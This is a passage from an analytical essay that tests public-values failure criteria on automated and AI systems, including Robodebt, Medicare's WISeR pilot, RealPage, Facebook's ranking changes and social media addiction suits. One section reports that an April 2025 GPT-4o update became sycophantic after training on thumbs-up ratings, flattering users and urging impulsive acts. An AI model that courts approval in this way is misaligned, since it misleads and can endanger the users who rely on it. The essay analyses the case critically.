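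These sums are poor measures of the original harm. A flat €30,000 is more than some parents lost and far less than others lost, and much of the budget results from how the government chose to run the programme.

### The diagnosis in the Dutch case

Article 20 of the Dutch constitution is an unusually direct source for the value at stake, because it makes the population's means of subsistence a concern of the government. Recovering one or more full years of childcare benefit left many families with debts of tens of thousands of euros, often over small errors or missing paperwork. A court has now held that the recovery also harmed children, who had never applied for anything, which further supports treating it as a threat to subsistence.

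The other public bodies did not remedy this. The Council of State upheld the rule for years. Families could not use Article 20 of the constitution to overturn the benefits law, because Dutch courts may not strike down an act of parliament as unconstitutional. Private lenders could do little for parents who already owed the state large sums.

The government originally cited fraud as its justification. Some people had cheated the benefits system, and politicians of most parties had demanded tougher controls after a well-publicised case in 2013. This could justify more checks, but not taking €10,000 over a €500 gap from a family that had deceived nobody.

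There is high confidence that the recovery policy threatened families' subsistence, but only moderate confidence that the risk model did. The model influenced who was checked, but officials applied the recovery rule and could do so without using the model. Attributing the whole scandal to an algorithm would therefore overstate the evidence.

### When the state is the threat

Both diagnoses rely on the later version of the criterion, which may just be the original stretched to fit cases everyone already condemns.

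Concern about subsistence applies at least as strongly to governments. Someone under pressure to sell a kidney can in principle refuse, but the Australian department could deduct money from a person's next benefit payment or take her tax refund, and she could not turn to another benefits office. It would therefore be hard to defend applying the criterion to the buyer of a kidney but not to the department.

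Extending it, however, weakens the requirement that the market also fall short. When the state is the only provider of income support, that requirement is nearly always met, so it excludes almost nothing. Without a meaningful market test, the diagnosis looks much like one of ordinary government failure. The analyst can still learn something by asking whether courts, ombudsmen and other public bodies corrected the agency, but that question is about government and has little to do with markets.

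The broader criterion could also rule out too many debt recoveries, since almost any recovery from a poor household cuts into its means of living, even if the household committed fraud and owes every cent. It seems better to separate whether a person owes the money from how fast the state may collect it. A threat to subsistence is a reason to collect a genuine debt more slowly, but it doesn't cancel the debt. Robodebt failed on both counts, since many people owed nothing and the department also pursued people in hardship. The Dutch family in the example owed €417 and was ruined by the other €9,583, which it didn't owe.

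### What subsistence adds to fairness and transparency

A reviewer checking Robodebt against a list of AI principles would have found many problems. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, which breaches transparency on any reading. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Fairness is harder to apply if it means equal treatment, as it does in many technical audits, because the department used the same formula for everyone. A broader reading would cover the demand for old payslips and the harm to casual workers.

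If the department had fixed only the transparency problem, each letter would show the division by 26 and explain the 60-cent rule. Some recipients would spot the error and object, which would be a gain. Others who did not open the letter, had no payslips or could not follow the sum would still lose part of their income. Under the subsistence criterion, the reviewer instead asks what a household will live on if the decision is wrong and nobody corrects it for a year.

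The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both kinds of remedy. Its recommendations on automated decisions would fit any list of AI principles. They include a clear route to review, plain explanations, access to algorithms for independent experts, and a body to audit systems for fairness and bias. A separate recommendation on debt recovery would have helped people who never understood the letter. Under it, the agency would consider each person's circumstances before starting to collect, respond to hardship, and generally pause collection while a debt is in dispute. The Commission reached this recommendation without Bozeman's criterion, so the criterion isn't essential, but it does make the question of subsistence harder to overlook.

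In the Dutch case, removing nationality from the risk model would have made the selection less discriminatory, but the selected families would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. A proportionate recovery rule would have prevented most of the ruin, yet an analyst who looked only at subsistence could then have approved a system in which staff still checked foreign nationals more often because of their passports. Discrimination can be serious even when those affected have enough to live on, and "fairness" is a more useful word for it than "subsistence".

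### Was it AI, and was it the law?

Robodebt was an automated decision system, but it contained no machine learning. A clerk with a calculator could have produced every one of its debts, though much more slowly. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says it was "not technically an AI system", but thinks the Commission's recommendations on automation may still be relevant to AI regulation.

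Better technology would not necessarily have prevented the harm, because the dangerous step was turning an estimate into a debt without evidence. Suppose the department had replaced averaging with a model that estimated people's fortnightly earnings from their occupation and work history, and that the model was right for nine recipients in ten. Of the 20,000 people sent notices each week, 2,000 would still have received a wrong figure. If the department had treated each estimate as proof, these people would have faced much the same loss and would have found the error harder to explain to a tribunal.

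The objection does limit what the case can prove. Any competent critic could identify the fault in averaging from a description of the method, and several did. Robodebt is therefore little evidence of how well the subsistence criterion works when the cause lies in a model's learned behaviour, which may become visible only in testing. The Dutch risk model did learn from data, but so much of the damage came from the recovery rule that it isn't a clear test either.

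A different defence in the Dutch case is that officials applied the law as the highest competent court read it, so the fault may have been in the law rather than the software. There is much truth in this. The court changed its reading in 2019 without waiting for parliament to rewrite the statute, which suggests that the earlier severity was partly the judges' choice. Officials also had choices, such as how much proof to demand and whether to stop payments before an investigation was complete.

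This defence doesn't refute a diagnosis of value misalignment, because a deployment can be misaligned even when the cause lies in the law. A risk model that selects families for checks harms them if the checks have harmful consequences, and whoever deploys it ought to know what those consequences are. But the defence exposes a weakness of the criterion, which gives both scandals the same name although they had different causes and needed different remedies. The Australian department could have ended the harm at any time by following the existing statute, but a Dutch official who strictly followed the law before October 2019 would still have demanded the full €10,000.

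## Benefit hoarding: who captures the gains from an AI system

The money that Robodebt took from people went to the government. In other deployments, a private party may keep part of what the public loses. Benefit hoarding is the failure criterion meant for these cases. An analyst has to show that there is a good the public should have, that a person or group has captured it, and that the capture limits who else receives it. In his slides, Bozeman calls these goods "equity goods" and holds that everyone should get them freely and equitably, other things being equal.

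Suppose a city pays a company to forecast floods from the city's own river sensors, so that every resident gets a warning. The company is hoarding a benefit if it sells each warning to insurers an hour before releasing it to everyone else, even if it earns little by doing so. If everyone gets the warnings on time, a 40% profit is expensive for taxpayers but isn't hoarding. If the company overcharges the city because no competitor can do the work, that is monopoly pricing. If residents with cars can escape more easily than those without, the inequality fits Bozeman and Johnson's criterion of progressive opportunity better.

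Hoarding and monopoly pricing overlap if the company charges residents directly and some can't afford the warnings. Whether the pricing counts as hoarding then depends on whether society had agreed that everyone should have the warnings. A monopolist who overcharges for concert tickets also excludes people, but that isn't hoarding, because few people think society owes everyone a concert.

### How Medicare pays for refusals

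Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In its original form, the government pays for treatment directly, and doctors have rarely needed approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot introduces advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), CMS hired private technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI. If a doctor treats a patient without requesting approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

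CMS normally pays its regional contractors for what their reviews cost. Under WISeR, it pays the companies a share of "averted expenses", according to the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). GAO also concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR before it took effect.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out how the agency calculates the fee for refusing a request. In simplified form:

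fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends on that procedure in the region. Suppose it is $1,000 for an injection, with a discount of 10%, a payment rate of 15% and a quality adjustment of 0.9 (all invented figures). The company would earn $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.9 = $121.50 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. If the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS replaces the benchmark with the payment that the refusal averted.

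Several safeguards are supposed to prevent wrong refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company, and patients keep their usual rights of appeal. A company loses its fee if the doctor or patient gets the refusal reversed. It can earn only one fee per patient for a given procedure, but it bears the cost of every review. CMS also audits decisions, cuts the fees of slow or inaccurate companies and can remove them from the pilot.

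These rules make wrong refusals less profitable, but the company could still make money from them. Suppose each review costs the company $40. If the company wrongly refuses a request and the doctor gives up, it earns $121.50 more than it would have from an approval. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the company loses the fee and pays for another review. Wrong refusals would therefore make money on average unless doctors successfully challenged more than about three-quarters of them. Audits and the quality adjustment could wipe out this profit if auditors catch enough wrong refusals.

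The government has a reasonable case for WISeR. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and it chose procedures it considers prone to fraud or often of little value to patients. WISeR does not change what Medicare covers, so in principle no patient should lose treatment they are entitled to. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some private Medicare plans with similar technology could approve clear-cut requests almost instantly. Paying by results also means taxpayers don't pay for reviews that save nothing.

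The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) compares the fee to Medicare's existing arrangement with recovery auditors, who look for improper payments. But those auditors mostly work after treatment, so their mistakes cost hospitals and doctors money, while a mistaken refusal under WISeR can keep a patient from being treated.

### What happened in WISeR's first year

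Use of the procedures fell quickly. In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, Neprash and Barnett compared health records from the six WISeR states with those from other states over the pilot's first six months. The table shows the raw changes reported in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

| Services | WISeR states | Other states |
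|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

Levin-Scherz estimates that, relative to other states, use of the injections fell by about 15% and use of the other services by about 20%, though the raw figures imply a fall closer to 18% for the injections. Use of the services that CMS left out did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused most of the fall. The effect weakened in the second quarter.

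It is still unclear who gained from the drop in use. University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients needed the care they went without. Some doctors may also have stopped recommending the procedures because of the paperwork. The companies earn nothing when that happens, so the drop in use is a poor guide to how much they made.

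There is better evidence of delays. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials in those records, along with reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the foundation, but CMS had complained about some of the same problems. In February 2026 it told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and replied that it had dealt with most of the causes. In March CMS questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix Health, the Washington contractor.

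The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. According to Hanson, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were now taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials is hard to interpret because the pilot was meant to refuse unjustified treatment, but an 83-day wait is bad whatever the decision.

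In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The temporary funding law that has kept it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Is WISeR benefit hoarding?

The good at stake is timely treatment that Medicare covers. Patients are legally entitled to it, and access to health care had broad support in Bozeman's survey. The delays suggest that some patients waited too long for this treatment, so there is decent evidence that its distribution was limited.

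Capture is much harder to establish. If an injection would not have helped the patient, the company earned a fee for saving public money and did not hoard a benefit. If the patient did need it, Medicare may still keep most of the money saved, about 88% in the example. A rushed launch also explains many of the delays, and a company has little reason to want a backlog when CMS can cut its fees for late decisions.

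Confidence in a diagnosis of benefit hoarding is therefore low for now. Independent doctors could test it by reviewing a random sample of requests without knowing what the company had decided. If many refused requests met Medicare's criteria, the same review could be done for the regional contractors, which CMS still pays by cost to review some other procedures in advance. A clearly higher rate of wrong refusals at the WISeR companies would suggest that the fee was responsible, provided the cases were similarly difficult.

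Skin substitutes would be a good place to start, because the fee rises with what Medicare spends on a procedure. KFF, a health policy research organisation, finds in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services in the pilot. It adds that rising prices are the main reason for the growth in that spending, and that prior authorisation does not directly address prices.

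If the companies do refuse too much, better AI may not help, because the same contract would give a company with only human reviewers the same reason to refuse.

### RealPage and ordinary market failure

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it under antitrust law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents, leases and vacancies, and that its software used the pooled data to recommend rents to each of them. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software, which they said it held about 80% of. RealPage denied breaking the law and argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, which could be for lower rents as well as higher ones.

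Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and lets 98 of them at $2,000 a month, earning $196,000. If the landlord alone raises the rent to $2,100, some tenants move to cheaper buildings nearby. With only 85 flats let, income falls to $178,500. But if the neighbouring landlords raise their rents too, tenants have fewer places to go. The landlord might then let 94 flats at $2,100 and earn $197,400, which is more than before even though four more homes are empty. Software that gives competing landlords similar advice from shared data could help them raise rents together without speaking to each other.

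The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software cost tenants an average of $70 a month in the buildings that used it. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. The company would also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and the proposal included no fine.

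If the allegations are right, the tenants paid too much and some homes stood empty needlessly. An economist can explain both as market failure, which occurs here when landlords coordinate instead of competing and push rents above the competitive level. The settlement follows from that diagnosis, since it is meant to make the landlords compete again.

Benefit hoarding adds very little here. The landlords own the flats, and US federal law gives people no general right to a home, so these flats are probably not a good that should be available to everyone. If an analyst appealed to "widely shared economic prosperity", from Nelson and Bozeman's list, almost any high price would count as hoarding. The diagnosis would be more convincing if the software kept people out of homes that a government had subsidised for low-income tenants.

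Competition is also a limited remedy. A family that can't afford $2,100 in rent may not be able to afford $2,000 either. If society owes the family housing, the failure is that neither landlords nor the state supplied it, which would be true even if RealPage had never existed.

### Algorithmic attention rents at Amazon

Anyone can search for a product on Amazon, but shoppers can still lose out if Amazon sells the top places in the results. Economists call profit above what a competitive market would allow "rent," and a company can earn it by controlling something scarce. Here the scarce thing is shoppers' attention, so researchers call the extra profit an algorithmic attention rent.

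O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, describes how benefit hoarding can develop. Amazon's search results were useful at first, and shoppers learned to click on the top ones. Amazon then gave more of those places to advertisers, but shoppers kept clicking out of habit. Sellers now have to pay for positions they used to earn through quality and reputation, and they pass some of the cost on to customers. O'Reilly and his colleagues found that the most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms, which take account of quality, price and popularity.

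O'Reilly objects to advertising that almost entirely replaces the best results, not to every rent. A company that invents a better search algorithm may deserve high profits for a while, and some advertising helps little-known sellers find customers.

Amazon replied that the research overstated what its limited data could support. It said it clearly labels advertisements as "Sponsored", that sellers can choose whether to advertise, and that independent sellers' sales are growing faster than its own. The last point weakens O'Reilly's evidence that in late 2023 Amazon's online sales grew by 9% in a year, while its income from services to independent sellers grew by 20%. If those sellers' own sales also grew by about 20%, Amazon may simply have handled more orders at the same fees. The 27% growth in advertising income is harder to explain this way.

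The findings on price and rank make it plausible that Amazon captured value from shoppers and sellers. It is less clear that the public had a claim to that value, since Amazon is a private shop and shoppers can buy elsewhere, though sellers would struggle to sell elsewhere. The concept of economic rent already describes the problem and, unlike the benefit hoarding criterion, separates rewards for innovation from the abuse of a strong position. But benefit hoarding would be the obvious diagnosis if a public health service let clinics buy the top places in its appointment search.

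### Claude Mythos Preview and limits for safety

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because, it said, the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. A company that wanted to favour its most valuable customers could have restricted access in much the same way.

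Nobody has a right to a particular AI model, but public safety is on Nelson and Bozeman's list and depends partly on secure software. A small hospital outside the programme may have had to wait for protection that a selected company already had. But a general release would have given the model to the hospital's attackers at the same time. Knowing who had access is not enough to tell whether safety was the real reason for restricting it.

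| Evidence | Suggests safety | Suggests hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | The model is clearly more dangerous than those already on sale | It is no more dangerous than they are |
| Choice of organisations | Many people depend on their software | They are large customers or business partners |
| Repairs to the flaws they find | Everyone who uses the software gets them | Only the selected organisations benefit |
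| Changes over time | Access widens as safeguards improve or rivals catch up | The limit remains after the danger has passed |

The independent tests mostly support Anthropic. A June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Since organisations must find flaws before repairing them, those outside the programme may have missed less than the publicity suggested. The seven-month estimate also suggests that other models would probably catch up, so the original reason for the limit would not last for years.

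Anthropic widened access fairly quickly. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. This is consistent with having limited access for safety, though a company might also start with a select few to build demand. It would be more informative to know why each organisation was chosen and what happened to the flaws they found. Benefit hoarding seems unlikely on the evidence so far (moderate confidence).

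### What a principle list would miss

Nelson's essay in Issues in Science and Technology lists the usual AI principles, including transparency, human control, and fairness and nondiscrimination. None of them directly concerns who keeps the gains from a system. A reviewer could discuss this under fairness, but that principle is paired with nondiscrimination and is more likely to lead reviewers to compare error rates between groups.

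On paper, WISeR does quite well by these standards. CMS has published its payment method, a clinician reviews every refusal, and the same coverage criteria apply to everyone. A reviewer could confirm all of this without asking what the company earns from a refusal. Amazon's labels could also pass a transparency check even if shoppers paid more for worse products.

Some lists come closer. The OECD's principles include inclusive growth, and Whittlestone and colleagues suggest asking whether a use of AI that benefits one group harms another. But neither covers the problem of a gatekeeper who profits by withholding something people are already entitled to.

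The criterion is most useful in that situation, so it suits WISeR better than RealPage or Amazon, even though the evidence against WISeR is still incomplete. An auditor could look for the problem before testing the AI by reading the contract and working out what the company earns from an approval, a correct refusal and a wrong refusal.

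## Short time horizons and irreplaceable resources

In O'Reilly's account, Amazon's shoppers kept clicking on the top results after the results got worse, so clicks alone could not show the damage. Many AI systems learn from similar signals, which arrive within seconds, while any harm may take years to appear. The short time horizon criterion applies to such cases if they harm a public value.

### Why quick signals mislead

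A feed-ranking system estimates how likely a user is to click on, share or reply to each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates first. The users' reactions then become training data for the next version. Chatbot developers can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer in much the same way. They would presumably like to know whether a person is better informed a year later, but they can measure a thumbs-up today. The two are usually somewhat related, but training can weaken that relationship by favouring answers that earn a thumbs-up whether or not they are helpful.

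Companies often check a change with an A/B test, which gives the old version to some users and the new version to others. Suppose a social network tests a ranking formula for two weeks. Each user immediately writes 5% more comments, but the formula also drives away an extra 1% of the remaining users every month. After two weeks, comments are up by about 4.5%, so the network adopts the formula. The gain disappears within five months, and after a year comments are 7% lower than they would have been under the old formula.

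This network has made a business mistake, but it has not necessarily harmed a public value. Because it is losing its own users, it has a good reason to run longer tests, but much less reason to look for slow harm to outsiders. If the formula made politicians more hostile to each other, even a ten-year test might show only a gain in comments. Economists would call that harm a negative externality, so ordinary market failure is a rival explanation for many such cases.

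Training a system only on today's reactions leaves out future losses entirely, whereas the river authority at least included them at a discounted value.

### What must have been knowable

It is hard to judge in hindsight whether a harm was foreseeable, because large organisations produce so many warnings that an investigator can usually find one that came true and may never see the many that did not.

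The criterion therefore needs a test of what was knowable on the date of the decision. A harm was knowable if the decision-maker had evidence that this kind of harm was likely, or could have obtained it with an effort that was small compared with the stakes. The evidence might be a test result, published research on similar systems or a specific warning from someone in a position to know. A general worry that social media is bad for democracy is not enough. Keeping a system in use is also a decision with its own date, so a company can be at fault for keeping a feature even if it was blameless when it launched it.

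Courts already use a similar standard. Jurors in Los Angeles Superior Court found that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram's design was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way (*Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026).

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to reconstruct what happened next.

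Zuckerberg presented the change as a long-term one. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends, and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to the documents, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017 and it feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook measured success in points, giving one for a like, five for a reshare without text and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Posts that start arguments do well under such a system. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising the post or arguing about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes before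 any multiplier.

By the company's measures, the change mostly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019, reported by CNN Business and carried by KVIA, MSI had quickly helped with the engagement problem. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. The documents contain a series of warnings as well.

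| Date | What Facebook learned or did |
|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse |
| Autumn 2018 | BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest |
| April 2019 | Researchers reported that European parties had turned more negative, and a data scientist proposed limiting reshares that travel far from the original poster |
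| Spring 2020 | After promising tests, Facebook weakened the boost for likely reshares and comments on civic and health information |
| April 2020 | Zuckerberg resisted extending that fix to other content if it reduced engagement |
| August 2021 | Facebook announced wider tests of giving such signals less weight for political content |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing the fixes, wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was willing to test the broader change, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

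Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Stone is right about the history, but a ranking change can worsen a division it did not create. Backstrom's reply is a fair defence of the launch but a weaker defence of what happened in April 2020, when that team had a fix and the company would not extend it if that reduced engagement.

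The harm was therefore not clearly knowable in January 2018, but it was by April 2019, and a year later Facebook also had evidence that a remedy worked. The public value at risk is democratic governance, from Nelson and Bozeman's list, since voters need to hear arguments and not only insults. The evidence that this value suffered is weaker than the evidence that Facebook knew of the danger. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, but parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negativity. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and so had an interest in complaining.

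### What experiments on feeds have found

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They collected tweets from both feeds for about 800 users in February 2023 and asked the users about them. Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 38%.

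Users said the hostile tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choice of political tweets. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Asking users is therefore only a partial remedy, since a feed that satisfies everyone could still leave them poorly informed about their opponents.

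The largest experiment on removing the algorithm gave a more reassuring result. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They studied 23,391 consenting users on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, and switched a random group on each platform to a chronological feed for three months while the others kept the usual one.

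People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political polarisation nor their knowledge of politics changed significantly.

This is good evidence that switching one person to a chronological feed for three months does little to that person's politics. It is weaker evidence about the harm described in Facebook's memos, because that harm came largely from publishers and parties changing what they posted. Nearly everyone else in the country kept the algorithmic feed during the experiment, so politicians had no reason to post differently. The chronological feed may also have had good and bad effects that cancelled out. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to Science that Meta had introduced emergency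 measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group was not using the normal algorithm.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a narrower change. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension for a ten-day experiment. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Platforms usually control such experiments because they control the feed, but this one did not need X's cooperation.

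People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers equate this with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The shift is small for one person and may not last.

The two randomised experiments are compatible, because one changed the order of all posts and the other changed exposure to one kind of post. Together with the Twitter audit, they make it plausible that engagement ranking worsens political hostility. A claim about long-term damage would require following people for years, and none of the three studies did so. Confidence that Facebook's ranking was a public values failure is therefore moderate for the period from April 2019 and low for the launch.

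### The chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

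The cause was partly a reward signal, a score that training teaches a model to increase. OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the changes weakened its primary signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Even a modest weight on such a signal can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If thumbs-up counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. Training would then favour the flattering answer, even though most of the weight is still on the better signal.

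OpenAI had some warning. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company launched it after good results in A/B tests with users. Nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic had already reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

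OpenAI's best excuse is that deeply personal advice had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus, as it explained in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. That makes it more understandable that OpenAI overlooked the danger to someone in distress, but it does not explain why a company that was training on approval had no test for flattery. Such a test would have taken little effort compared with the harm at stake. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million, so harm to one in 100,000 would have affected 5,000 people.

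The relevant public value is public health, including mental health. There is good evidence that the model behaved badly but little evidence that three days of this behavior caused lasting harm, and OpenAI removed the update after users complained. This looks more like a bad objective that its developer corrected than a public values failure, and confidence in the second diagnosis is low. That diagnosis would be stronger if a company kept a flattering model for years because people used it more.

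### Addictive design in the US courts

Thousands of US lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their products to keep children using them compulsively. As of November 2026, very few had reached a verdict. Judges had picked some of the lawsuits as "bellwethers", test cases meant to show both sides how juries respond and what the remaining cases might be worth.

The first of these verdicts came on 25 March 2026 in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. The jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her a total of $6 million. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies.

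Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June, rejecting the companies' defence under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post (Insurance Journal, 2026). In her view, K.G.M. had presented a case that the harm came from the design, not the content. She also found substantial evidence that YouTube used features that would maximise engagement "to the point of creating addiction" (quoted in MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta appealed against the verdict in July.

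A New Mexico jury found thousands of violations by Meta and imposed a $375 million penalty in March. In August, the judge added $567 million to address harm to young people and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta disagrees with the verdict.

Most other cases due for trial have ended in settlements. The largest came on 26 August, eight days after four states began a trial against Meta in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). About $12 billion of the main sum is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations.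 Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A federal judge has approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

In early November, Snap settled with two teenagers during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial. The other three companies had already settled with them, so the trial ended without a verdict. Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026) reports that nearly 3,000 coordinated cases are still proceeding in that court. In May, the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) had listed a federal case brought by Tucson's school district as next in line for trial, in January 2027.

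The public value at stake is children's health. The evidence that Meta could have known of the danger is fairly strong, because a jury considered that question. The evidence of harm to children in general is weaker, because K.G.M.'s jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. The law professor Gregory Dickinson notes in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) that it is hard for a plaintiff to prove that a particular feature caused her illness. He thinks companies are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a massive verdict. Settlements are therefore poor evidence for or against harm. Confidence in a short time horizon diagnosis is moderate for Instagram and lower for the industry as a whole.

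The criterion does help in judging the remedy. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram by default, block them from midnight to 6am, and hide the number of likes on posts (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026)). These rules reduce exposure, but Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* points out that they leave the algorithmic feed largely untouched. Meta can still rank posts by engagement during the two hours, and need only remind teenagers four times a year that they can switch to a chronological feed. Few may switch, since fewer than 2% of young users adopted some of Meta's earlier safety tools. Those who do may not benefit much, because Meta has offered such a feed in the European Union for years without measurable evidence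 that young people became happier or more satisfied.

The usage limits last only five years, or up to ten if the other companies accept stricter ones. A child who is eight today will reach 13, Instagram's minimum age, about when the five-year limits expire.

### Wikipedia and the people who write it

A longer time horizon would not help a decision-maker who wrongly assumed that what a policy destroyed could be replaced. The substitutability criterion covers this mistake, as it did with the replacement marsh. Wikipedia is a useful test for AI because its articles are easy to copy, but the volunteer community that writes them is not.

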